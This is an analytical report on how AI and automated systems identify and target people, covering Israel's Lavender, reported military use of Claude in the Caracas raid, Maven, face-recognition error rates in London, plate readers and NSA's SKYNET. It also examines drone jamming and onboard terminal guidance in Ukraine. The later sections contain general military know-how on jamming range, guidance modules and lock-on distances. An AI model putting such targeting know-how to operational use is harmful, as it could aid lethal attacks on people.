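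Israeli soldiers also told The Washington Post, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, that the army obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used face recognition to compare them with Lavender's records. If so, some targets received a better identity check than a 20-second test for a male voice. According to the same account, the army used software to clear the bombing of 50 buildings. The software compared the number of active phones with the area's population, and the army went ahead if less than a quarter of the residents seemed to be present. This method misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat.

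More recent reports concern the data behind the systems. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, according to Diario TI. On 16 November 2026, The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that an Israeli army department had sent 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 and told Amazon it would use the company's face-recognition service. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) adds that soldiers had routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints, and that the army compared the pictures with its databases to flag suspected militants.

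Abraham co-wrote that Guardian report and co-directed *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary built on anonymous military testimony. Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group, objects that nobody can identify the film's sources or check their claims against particular orders and strikes. He is right about this limitation, though soldiers who describe secret operations under their own names risk prosecution. Repeating Abraham's figures elsewhere adds little evidence for them. In June 2026 the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper condemning the use of Lavender, but they told netzpolitik.org, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), that they relied in particular on Abraham's work. They also drew on Associated Press reporting and judged the system, as described, technically plausible.

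In the same interview, Woodcock cites a figure from Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms supplier, of 850,000 targets detected between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. She suggests that the army therefore targeted around half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. The figure does not support this, because it includes Lebanon and counts detections. Those may be of vehicles and other objects as well as people, and a system could detect the same person or object repeatedly.

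Another dispute is whether the software caused the killing or supplied a justification for it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that it did both, because it produced targets quickly and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, summarised his article in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. According to that summary, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard after 48 hours of war that the army had hit 1,500 targets, he asked why it was not 5,000. If that exchange took place, the demand for more targets came from the prime minister. B. also described superiors shouting for more. An army under such orders might have bombed as heavily without Lavender, but it would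 have had far fewer named individuals to link to the houses it bombed.

### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. The following month The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in the operation. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the military had access to the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to the text reprinted by To Vima (2026). The Defense Department declined to comment.

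Two unnamed sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. In *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, Axios said it could not confirm what the model did and that it was unclear whether the Palantir partnership was involved. Anthropic would not confirm or deny that Claude was used in any particular operation. The reports worsened a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over the terms of use. Two news organisations therefore have sources for the claim that Claude played some part, but nobody has shown publicly that it helped to find Maduro.

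Axios reports that the military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. If analysts had 400 reports about a man who sleeps in a different house every few nights, for example, a language model could translate them, extract each statement about where he slept, arrange these by date and list the ones that contradict each other. During a raid, it could summarise incoming messages for a commander who has no time to read them all.

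The model could also invent a detail, or treat five reports as independent confirmation when all five repeat one informant. Analysts can catch both errors if every line of the summary cites the original report and they have time to read it. They are more likely to have that time in the months before a raid than during it. These are general points, not an account of what Claude did in Caracas.

### Maven

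The best-known American targeting software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in an April 2017 memorandum. Its first task was to help analysts process drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. According to a Defense Department news article that July, the software would search for 38 classes of object. The project's head, Colonel Drew Cukor, hoped the software would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work.

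Palantir built the later platform, which combines such detections with other intelligence on a shared map where staff can manage targets. In May 2024 the Defense Department announced a $480 million contract with the company for a Maven Smart System prototype. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version for its headquarters to help with targeting, planning and combining intelligence.

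These official descriptions concern a different task from Lavender's. Software can detect a person in drone video, but someone still has to establish who it is. A platform that combines the video with intercepted calls and informants' reports could help identify the person, but the announcements do not document a hunt for a named individual. Palantir's part in Maven does not show that the military used the system against Maduro either, and neither The Wall Street Journal nor Axios mentions Maven in connection with the raid.

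### Khamenei

AI's role in the killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 is better described than its role in the capture of Maduro. According to Financial Express' *Iran’s traffic cameras hacked, AI used, then Trump gave go order*, an unnamed official said that Israel had used AI tools to sort through the data it was collecting on Iran's leaders and their movements, and that Unit 8200 did most of the work. The software that compiled the dossiers on the bodyguards may or may not have been one of these tools. The Financial Times article, as reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper The News, describes that software as "complex algorithms", which could mean anything from a neural network to a program that counts how often a car appears.

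Khamenei's routines showed the attackers where he usually was, but they also needed to know that he would be in his compound that Saturday morning. Israeli intelligence detected the meeting, and the CIA learned that Khamenei would attend, according to NDTV's *How Mossad Spies, Traffic Cameras Sealed Khamenei's Fate*. The attackers then brought the strike forward. In July, Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026) described the attack as an Israeli strike based on American intelligence. The public evidence therefore supports a role for AI in the years of preparation, but it does not show whether software or the CIA's human source supplied the decisive information about his location.

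### The military case

Speed is one of several reasons armed forces give for using these tools. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day in May 2021. He was describing The Gospel, a program that proposes buildings and other sites as targets. His figures measure how fast staff could nominate targets, not how many of the nominations were sound. RUSI, a British defence research institute, judges that Israel used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

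Speed has military value against someone who moves, because he may leave before analysts finish identifying him. But the seven-hour gap between an alert and a bomb suggests that slow identification was not the problem in at least some strikes. Checking the house again just before the attack would have helped more than producing the list faster.

Supporters also argue that software can process more evidence than people can. The Unit 8200 commander's book calls human staff a "bottleneck" because no number of analysts could read everything an intelligence service collects on a whole population. The missile-squad commanders of 2021 are an example of what such searches may find, though the only source for this is the unit's own officer. But more data add little if they all come from one source, as the database entries for the flat in Oak Street did.

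B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". Grief and anger do distort judgement, and a program applies the same threshold to everyone. But people set that threshold, and by B.'s own account they lowered it under pressure from superiors, so the program applied the lower threshold throughout Gaza.

The remaining argument is that better intelligence exposes fewer troops. No Americans died in the Maduro raid, although Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their own personnel did. NDTV reports that Israeli pilots attacking Iran used missiles that can hit a target the size of a dining table from more than 1,000 km away. The missiles' range kept those pilots out of danger, and nobody has shown that AI reduced the risk in Caracas. To support the claim, an armed force would have to compare similar operations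 with and without the software, counting its own losses, civilian deaths and mistaken identities, but no such comparison is public.

### Capture and killing

Captors can check a prisoner's identity by comparing his fingerprints or papers with their records. Maduro was alive when he reached New York, so officials could check that they had the right man. In Gaza, some mistakes came to light because soldiers detained people instead of killing them. According to Hürriyet Daily News, The New York Times reported in March 2024 that soldiers had detained civilians because face recognition wrongly identified them as suspected militants.

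Those checks are still possible if someone recovers the body, but according to Abraham's sources, the army no longer tried to make them for junior targets. TRT Haber, summarising Ben Daniel, reports that when the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist". If that is accurate, a man whom Lavender marked by mistake and the army then killed would appear in the army's records as a correct identification.

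## How often do these systems point to the wrong person or place?

A pursuit can go wrong in four ways, and a published accuracy figure usually covers one of them. Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent, for example, covered only whether the people it marked were linked to Hamas, not whether they were in the house when the bomb fell.

| Error | Example | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | A camera matches a passer-by to someone else's photograph | Face-recognition tests, police counts of false alerts |
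| Wrong location | A phone estimate covers several houses and officers search one of them | Almost none |
| Outdated location | The address was right until the person moved | Almost none |
| Person who should not be on the list | The warrant has lapsed, or software selected an innocent person | Lavender's 10 percent, from an internal check |

A low rate of one kind of error does not mean that other kinds are rare. For example, a camera can correctly recognise a man but flag him for a warrant that a judge withdrew last week.

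### The base rate

Even for wrong identity, the usual figures are easy to misread. Suppose cameras scan one million people, 100 of whom are wanted, and the system detects 90 percent of those, giving 90 correct alerts. If it also wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others, it raises about 100 false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 90 out of 190, or about 47 percent. If it wrongly matches one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alerts, and precision falls to about 8 percent.

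The general formula is

precision = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of people scanned who are wanted), *d* is the share of wanted people the system detects, and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly matches. In the second case the system is right about 99.9 percent of the innocent people it scans, yet more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent. A salesman can truthfully quote the first number, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the second. To reach 99 percent precision in this crowd, the system could make only about one false match per million people.

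### London's street cameras

London's Metropolitan Police publishes enough data to calculate the precision of a system in use. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment of its live face-recognition cameras. The entries from 6 January to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, which puts precision at about 99.4 percent.

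Staff judged about 50 other alerts to be correct without confirming them, and four log entries leave a total of 13 alerts unclassified. If all of these alerts were wrong, precision would still be about 97 percent.

The Met does much better than the system in the example, partly because it makes few false matches, about one per 270,000 faces. It also has a higher base rate, because its watch list holds about 18,000 people and the police mostly park the vans in crime hotspots. The cameras raised about 600 correct alerts per million faces, against 90 in the example.

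Two trials show how much the base rate matters. *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (Biometric Update) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a railway trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but led directly to no arrests. The two trials had about the same rate of false alerts per face scanned.

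In its log, the Met calculates the "false alert rate" by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. In Cricklewood on 3 August, one of six alerts was false, or 17 percent. The log gives the rate as 0.028 percent because 3,500 people walked past. Both figures are correct, but only the 17 percent figure helps to judge the next alert. The share of alerts that are false has fallen since 2020, when it was 87.5 percent, according to South East Londoner, though that figure comes from only eight alerts.

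Precision also depends on two settings the police choose. One is the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach before the system raises an alert. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software in 2022 by planting volunteers in a crowd. At a threshold of 0.60 and with 10,000 people on the list, the software detected 89 percent of the volunteers on the list and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 other people. At that rate, a list of 18,000 would have produced about 1,400 false alerts in 2026 instead of 17. The Met now uses 0.64, which probably explains much of the difference.

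A higher threshold also means the system misses more people. The Met cannot tell from its log how many wanted people walked past without an alert, because nobody knows they were there. To measure this, it would have to put volunteers on the list again and count how many trigger an alert at the current threshold.

The other setting is the length of the list. In the laboratory's test, a list one-tenth as long produced about one-tenth as many false alerts. If the Met lengthened its list a hundredfold by adding people who never come to London, it would get about 1,700 false alerts and no more correct ones. Precision would fall to about 63 percent, even though the software would be just as good.

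Whether the right people are on the list is a separate question. Only about half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that most people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest. The Met does not count these cases as errors, because it deliberately lists people under court-imposed conditions as well as fugitives. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (Reuters, 2026) describes officers questioning a man and letting him go; the police later explained that the alert concerned such conditions. The match may have been correct, but counting every correct alert as a fugitive found would overstate the system's success roughly twofold.

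### False alerts and ethnicity

The Met recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to its latest annual report. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

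Whether that is right depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. In the 2021 census, 13.5 percent of Londoners were Black. If the same share of the people scanned were Black, and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance that eight or more out of ten would be Black is about four in a million. If half of the people scanned were Black, the chance is about 5 percent, and the Met's answer is defensible. The true share is probably in between, since the vans often go to places such as Brixton and Croydon. The Met deletes unmatched faces at once, so it has no record of how many people of each race it scanned.

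The make-up of the watch list also affects who is wrongly flagged. If Black people are over-represented on it, a Black passer-by is compared with more faces that resemble his own, so he is more likely to trigger a false alert even if the software is equally good at comparing any two faces.

The software may also be part of the cause. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.60, but at lower thresholds the software falsely flagged Black people more often. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that, for many of the algorithms it tested, demographic gaps were much larger for false matches than for missed ones. Ten cases are too few to decide between these explanations. The 2026 log lists 17 more false alerts but does not record anyone's ethnicity.

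### Laboratory scores

NIST also runs the best-known test of face-recognition software. In its one-to-many evaluation, a program searches a large database for a given face, and NIST reports two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person with a match score above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone above the threshold.

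NIST ranks programs by how many people they miss when the threshold allows a fixed rate of false positives. That rate was three per 1,000 searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from NEC, the Japanese company that supplies the Met, missed 0.15 percent of people at a false positive rate of one per 1,000. It described this as identifying people correctly 99.85 percent of the time. But one false match per 1,000 people is the worse case in the base-rate example, where only about 9 percent of alerts would be correct even with almost no misses.

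IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-American supplier, says it came first in most categories in the latest round, including searches of mugshots of 12 million people. It also says it cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent from its 2025 entry. The company's claims give a ranking and a relative improvement, but a police force cannot use either to calculate how many false alerts to expect.

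A laboratory score can be better or worse than the result in the street. Searching 12 million faces is much harder than searching 18,000, and the Met can set a stricter threshold than NIST. But a mugshot or visa photograph shows someone facing the camera in good light, while a street camera films people who are walking and looking elsewhere. False matches can rise steeply once blur passes a certain level. NIST has a separate test for video of people who are not cooperating, as Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) explain in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*.

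Detectives searching for a face from old footage often use no similarity threshold. Grother, a NIST scientist, calls this "investigation" and distinguishes it from "lights out" identification, in which no person reviews the system's result. An investigator might ask for the eight most similar faces. If they belong to eight different people, at least seven are wrong, and all eight are wrong if the person sought is not in the database. The error rate of the person reviewing the faces is then the one that matters, and some wrongful arrests have followed when police did not check a candidate properly.

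### Number plates

Reading plates is simpler than recognizing faces, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose a plate reader photographs 20,000 plates a day and misreads 1 percent of them, or 200. Most misreadings do no harm, because the wrong number is not on any list. If one misreading in 500 produces a number that is on a list, the reader raises an average of 0.4 false alerts a day. If one car that police are looking for also passes each day, nearly three in ten alerts are false, even though the reader is 99 percent accurate.

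The share may be higher in practice. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, reported in *The Police Chief* magazine in 2018 that 37 percent of alerts from the city's fixed readers were misreads. Readers have probably improved since then, and one city's result does not give a national rate.

A misread license plate can have serious consequences because police treat stopping a stolen car as dangerous. In 2009 a license plate reader in San Francisco mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate, and officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. She was driving a Lexus, while the stolen vehicle was a GMC truck, according to a federal appeals court. In 2023 police in Española, New Mexico, held two sisters at gunpoint after a Flock reader mistook a 2 for a 7.

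Police can stop the wrong person even when a plate reader reads the plate correctly. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and made her and four children lie on the ground. Her plate number matched a stolen motorcycle's, but the motorcycle was registered in Montana. In 2018, officers in California stopped Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint in a rental car that had been reported stolen. The owner had recovered the car, but it was still listed as stolen. Both readings would count as successes in a test of how well a reader recognises characters.

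There is no national count of stops caused by misreads or outdated lists. Most of the known cases became public because the driver sued or an officer's body camera recorded the stop. These cases prove that such errors happen, but not whether they happen once in 1,000 alerts or once in ten.

### Wrong and old addresses

There is even less evidence about addresses. In January 2022, Denver police were looking for a stolen truck that contained guns and an old iPhone. The truck's owner traced the phone with Apple's Find My app, which marked the phone's possible location with a circle covering parts of several properties. The police treated the circle as an exact address, and an armed team searched one of the properties, the home of Ruby Johnson, who was 77 and had nothing to do with the theft. A jury awarded her $3.76 million in 2024.

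In 2017, FBI agents in Atlanta had the right address for a raid but broke into a different house. The agent in charge said his satellite navigation device had led him there, according to the Supreme Court's 2025 opinion in *Martin v. United States*. In Oklahoma City in April 2025, federal immigration officers searched the home of a family who had moved in about two weeks earlier. The officers went to the house they intended to search, but the warrant named previous residents.

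None of these raids is known to have started with an AI system, but an AI agent that ranks addresses relies on the same phone estimates and tenancy records, so it can repeat their errors and attach a confidence score to them. Nobody counts police raids across the United States, let alone those at wrong addresses. ICE's skip tracing has no public error rate either. With 1.5 million names, even a 5 percent error rate would send officers or contractors to 75,000 wrong homes.

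### SKYNET

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, used a programme called SKYNET to analyse records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan and look for a handful of al-Qaeda couriers. The software scored phones on features such as travel patterns, frequent SIM card changes and receiving calls but never making them. The Intercept published internal slides about the programme in May 2015, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

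According to the slides, when the NSA's program was set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people. A version with more training examples reduced this to 0.008 percent. Across 55 million phones, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, the better version would have found 500 of them, and about 10 percent of its alerts would have been correct. If there were 100, about 1 percent of its alerts would have been correct.

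Even the error rates are uncertain. Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup explained in Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA had tested the program on 100,000 randomly chosen people and seven known couriers. The agency trained it on six of the couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh. With seven cases, a measured miss rate of about half could reflect a true rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 percent. The figure of 0.008 percent would correspond to eight of the 100,000 people. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic" because there were too few known couriers to train and test such a program. The known couriers may also have behaved differently from those the NSA had not found, a problem that also affects positive-unlabelled learning in Gaza.

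The SKYNET slides describe a way to produce leads for analysts, and nothing in them shows the program choosing anyone for a drone strike. The science writer Martin Robbins made this point in The Guardian in reply to an Ars Technica headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. A list on which one name in ten is a real courier would be a remarkable success if analysts investigated every name before anyone acted. General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not talking about SKYNET in particular.

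The phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work took him to the places and people a courier would visit. The slides also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. If he was only a journalist, the program measured his movements correctly but drew the wrong inference from them. An analyst could have discovered the mistake with a web search, but one who trusted the label already on his file would have taken the high score as confirmation.

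### What agencies would have to publish

Precision can be calculated from two numbers, the alerts a system raised and how many of them were correct. An agency should also publish how many alerts it never confirmed as correct or false, so that outsiders can calculate the highest and lowest possible precision, as they can for London. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has almost the same columns as the Met's log, including unconfirmed alerts and arrests. Totals matter as well as percentages, because a percentage based on few alerts is uncertain. Sussex Police reported no false alerts among 61, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, but the true share of false alerts could still be about 5 percent.

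These registers are better than most police data. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A report by the police inspectorate suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how well searches of stored images work, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

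To cover all four errors, an agency would have to say what it counts as correct and record why each alert failed. For a plate reader, it would have to separate errors caused by misread characters from those caused by out-of-date lists. For skip tracing, ICE would need to publish how many addresses each contractor supplied, how old the underlying records were, how many addresses its officers visited and how often they found the person. It would need to count visits where nobody answered separately. After a strike on a building, an army would have to establish who was inside, including whether the intended target was there, using evidence other than the software's own label.

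## What happens when the person or the enemy resists?

People who know that someone is hunting them change their behaviour, but most published accuracy figures were measured on people who had no reason to do so. In the earlier example, cameras scan a million people, 100 of them wanted, and raise 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If half the wanted people learn to stay away from the cameras, correct alerts fall to 45. False alerts stay at about 100, because everyone else keeps walking past, so precision drops from 47 to 31 percent.

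Programs trained on past behaviour go wrong in a similar way. If militants in Gaza had learned which habits raised a Lavender score and stopped them, the program would have kept marking civilians who had the same habits for other reasons.

In a contested setting, someone is trying to hide from, deceive or disable the system. Each kind of interference violates a different assumption that the system relies on.

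| Interference | Assumption that fails | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Sensors detect whoever passes, as the police interception plans assumed | In a simulated escape, a detection rate of 0.07 for a fugitive trained to avoid pursuers, against 0.34 for a scripted one |
| Lost communications | The pilot can steer until impact | Hit rates of 30–50% in Ukraine, and as low as 10% for new pilots |
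| False position signals | Satellite navigation gives the true position | Less accurate Russian bombs, but no reliable figure for how much |
| Decoys | Whatever looks like the target is the target | No published rate |
| Changed identifiers | The phone or number plate still belongs to the same person | No published rate, though an Israeli officer blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that had changed hands |

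### Measures and countermeasures

Skydio, an American company whose drones some Florida police forces fly, designed its X2 drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio gave this account to Kateryna Bondar for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Skydio's staff had made more than 30 visits to Ukraine by 2024 and built a successor that copes better with jamming.

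Accuracy can also change within months, as it did with Russian glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite navigation. Ukraine jammed the navigation signals, and by March 2025 the bombs had become much less accurate, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which cites Forbes. Trench Art's *Ukraine Learned How to Jam Russian Bombs* reports that Russia then introduced a version that aircraft can release from more than 95 km away, beyond the jammers' reach. Russia also fitted better antennas, increasing the number of elements from four to eight and then to twelve. An antenna with several elements can weaken signals arriving from a jammer's direction.

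The Ukrainian outlet Texty estimated the accuracy of Russian guided bombs by counting craters in satellite images. In June 2025, on one stretch of the front, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On another stretch, from May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Accuracy fell slightly over those months, which the researchers think may reflect improved Ukrainian jamming. The measure is rough because Texty does not know where the Russians were aiming, and some of the rise could come from differences between the two places.

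Drones that rely on satellites have the same weakness. A false signal can, for instance, make a drone register an altitude much higher than its real one. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a reconnaissance drone that detects false signals by comparing the satellite reading with its own sensors. Other drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry account summarised by Euromaidan Press (2026). Camera navigation can be limited by altitude. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked up too few distinct features from higher up. The company later extended it to 300 metres.

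### How jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show video from the drone's camera. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the frequencies that carry the commands or the video, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal.

A jammer close to a drone can drown out a distant pilot's commands because, in open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 2,500 times as strong as the commands. A portable device can therefore protect a tank. CSIS puts the radius of such Russian devices at 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones with their own generators reach much further. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds, during which its pilot may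 be unable to see or steer.

Hills and buildings also block the pilot's radio signals, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A lorry doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot chasing it steers towards a place it has already left.

### The last stretch

Onboard guidance counters jamming by taking control before the drone reaches the jammed area. The pilot finds the target and places a cursor over it in the video. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the picture until impact, using much the same loop that keeps a police drone's camera on a suspect. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and computer that costs about $50 to $100. If the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target, some drones can hold their height, speed and direction until they are through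 the jamming.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones aimed at abandoned warehouses, where a surveillance drone had spotted signs of an enemy drone team. A new pilot and his navigator checked the building against a digital map, locked an A.I. drone onto it and let it go. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. Whether it harmed any soldiers is unclear.

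These modules are now common. One Ukrainian maker, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), they came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026, when Ukraine began using those longer-range drones against Russian supply convoys. Axe considers the jamming problem largely solved.

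### Recognising a vehicle, a decoy or a person

The software can track a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows. During a demonstration for The New York Times, a NORDA test pilot turned his unarmed drone around, and the cursor briefly indicated that he could lock on to the van he was sitting in.

Other programs do sort what they see into categories. ZIR, which CSIS describes, has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from 1 km away. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

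Decoys are a problem, but the CSIS study is inconsistent about how serious they are. Its summary credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, while the body reports that inflatable tanks and fake guns fool both algorithms and people. Developers keep retraining their models on new footage, which suggests that improvements don't last long. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* recalled hitting "what appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 km away, a strike he thought impossible without guidance. The guidance would have worked just as well on an inflatable tank. Fog, snow and darkness also reduce what ordinary cameras can see.

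Recognising a particular person is a different and much harder task than labelling a figure as infantry. Suppose a drone's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees. At 500 metres, a five-metre vehicle is about 36 pixels long and a face is about one pixel wide. A zoom lens would enlarge the face but narrow the view, making a moving person easier to lose.

No public account of the war shows a drone attacking a particular person because it recognised him. The guided strikes on record are against buildings, vehicles, guns and radars. A pilot could lock a drone on to a man whom an intelligence officer had already identified, but the drone would only be following a shape.

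### Hit rates

The best-known figures for guided drones rest on statements and interviews. The newest official trial is better documented but answers a narrower question.

| Evidence | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| CSIS interviews, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Official trial, September 2026 | Not tested | Six of seven makers hit the target in at least two of three attempts |

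The official spoke to Reuters, and The Christian Science Monitor carried his figures. He named jamming as the main problem. In October 2025, Kirichenko (2025) wrote that AI had already brought an improvement from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. These figures match the official's forecast so closely that they may come from it.

The CSIS figures have a broader basis, since interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. However, some of those companies sell guidance modules, and the figures are not based on counts of launches and hits. CSIS's claim that guidance makes success three to four times as likely holds only if the success rate without guidance is 20 percent. If that rate were 10 percent, success would become seven or eight times as likely. Highly skilled pilots, who CSIS estimates succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, would gain much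 less.

The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per lock or per launch. If six in ten drones get close enough to lock on, and three quarters of those hit, the rate is 75 percent per lock but 45 percent per launch. CSIS reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which suggests that its percentages are per launch, but the drones-per-target estimate may come from those same percentages.

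Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones under skilled human control. Both this and the higher hit rates can be true if the skilled pilot has a clear signal and the average pilot does not. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the average pilot's situation. Jajcay served six months with an FPV team before guidance became common.

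*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the 2026 trial as the first large one with a single scenario and fixed criteria. Each drone flew 2 km, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and had to hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The announcement mentions no jamming, decoys or other traffic. Three attempts are also very few. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, and one that hits 80 percent of the time still fails about one time in ten.

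Ukraine's Ministry of Defence adds that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and the trial. That shows wider use, but we can't calculate a hit rate without the number of launches. In another trial in 2026, eight makers' drones flew up to 25 km under several types of electronic interference, and the ministry reported that "certain solutions" completed the full cycle. That result is closer to the conditions that matter, but it isn't a hit rate either.

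### From a lost link to autonomy

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI becomes a vital alternative for guiding a drone when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It cites The Fourth Law's module, which can keep guiding the drone on its own after a person has chosen the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone works similarly, with an operator picking the target and the drone completing the attack on its own.

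If the target drives behind a barn after the link to the pilot is lost, a drone that can only follow it will miss. A drone that can search for it again, or choose another vehicle like it, may still hit a target. The military reason for giving the software that choice is therefore strongest when the pilot cannot see the picture, correct a mistake or call off the attack. Nobody can then stop the drone if a bus pulls out in front of the target or the soldiers raise their hands.

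Longer lock ranges increase the time between lock-on and impact. NORDA's first modules steered the last 400 metres, which takes 14 seconds at 100 km/h. By summer 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres, which takes 72 seconds at the same speed. This lets a pilot lock on well outside the jammer's reach, but it also gives people more time to walk into the target area.

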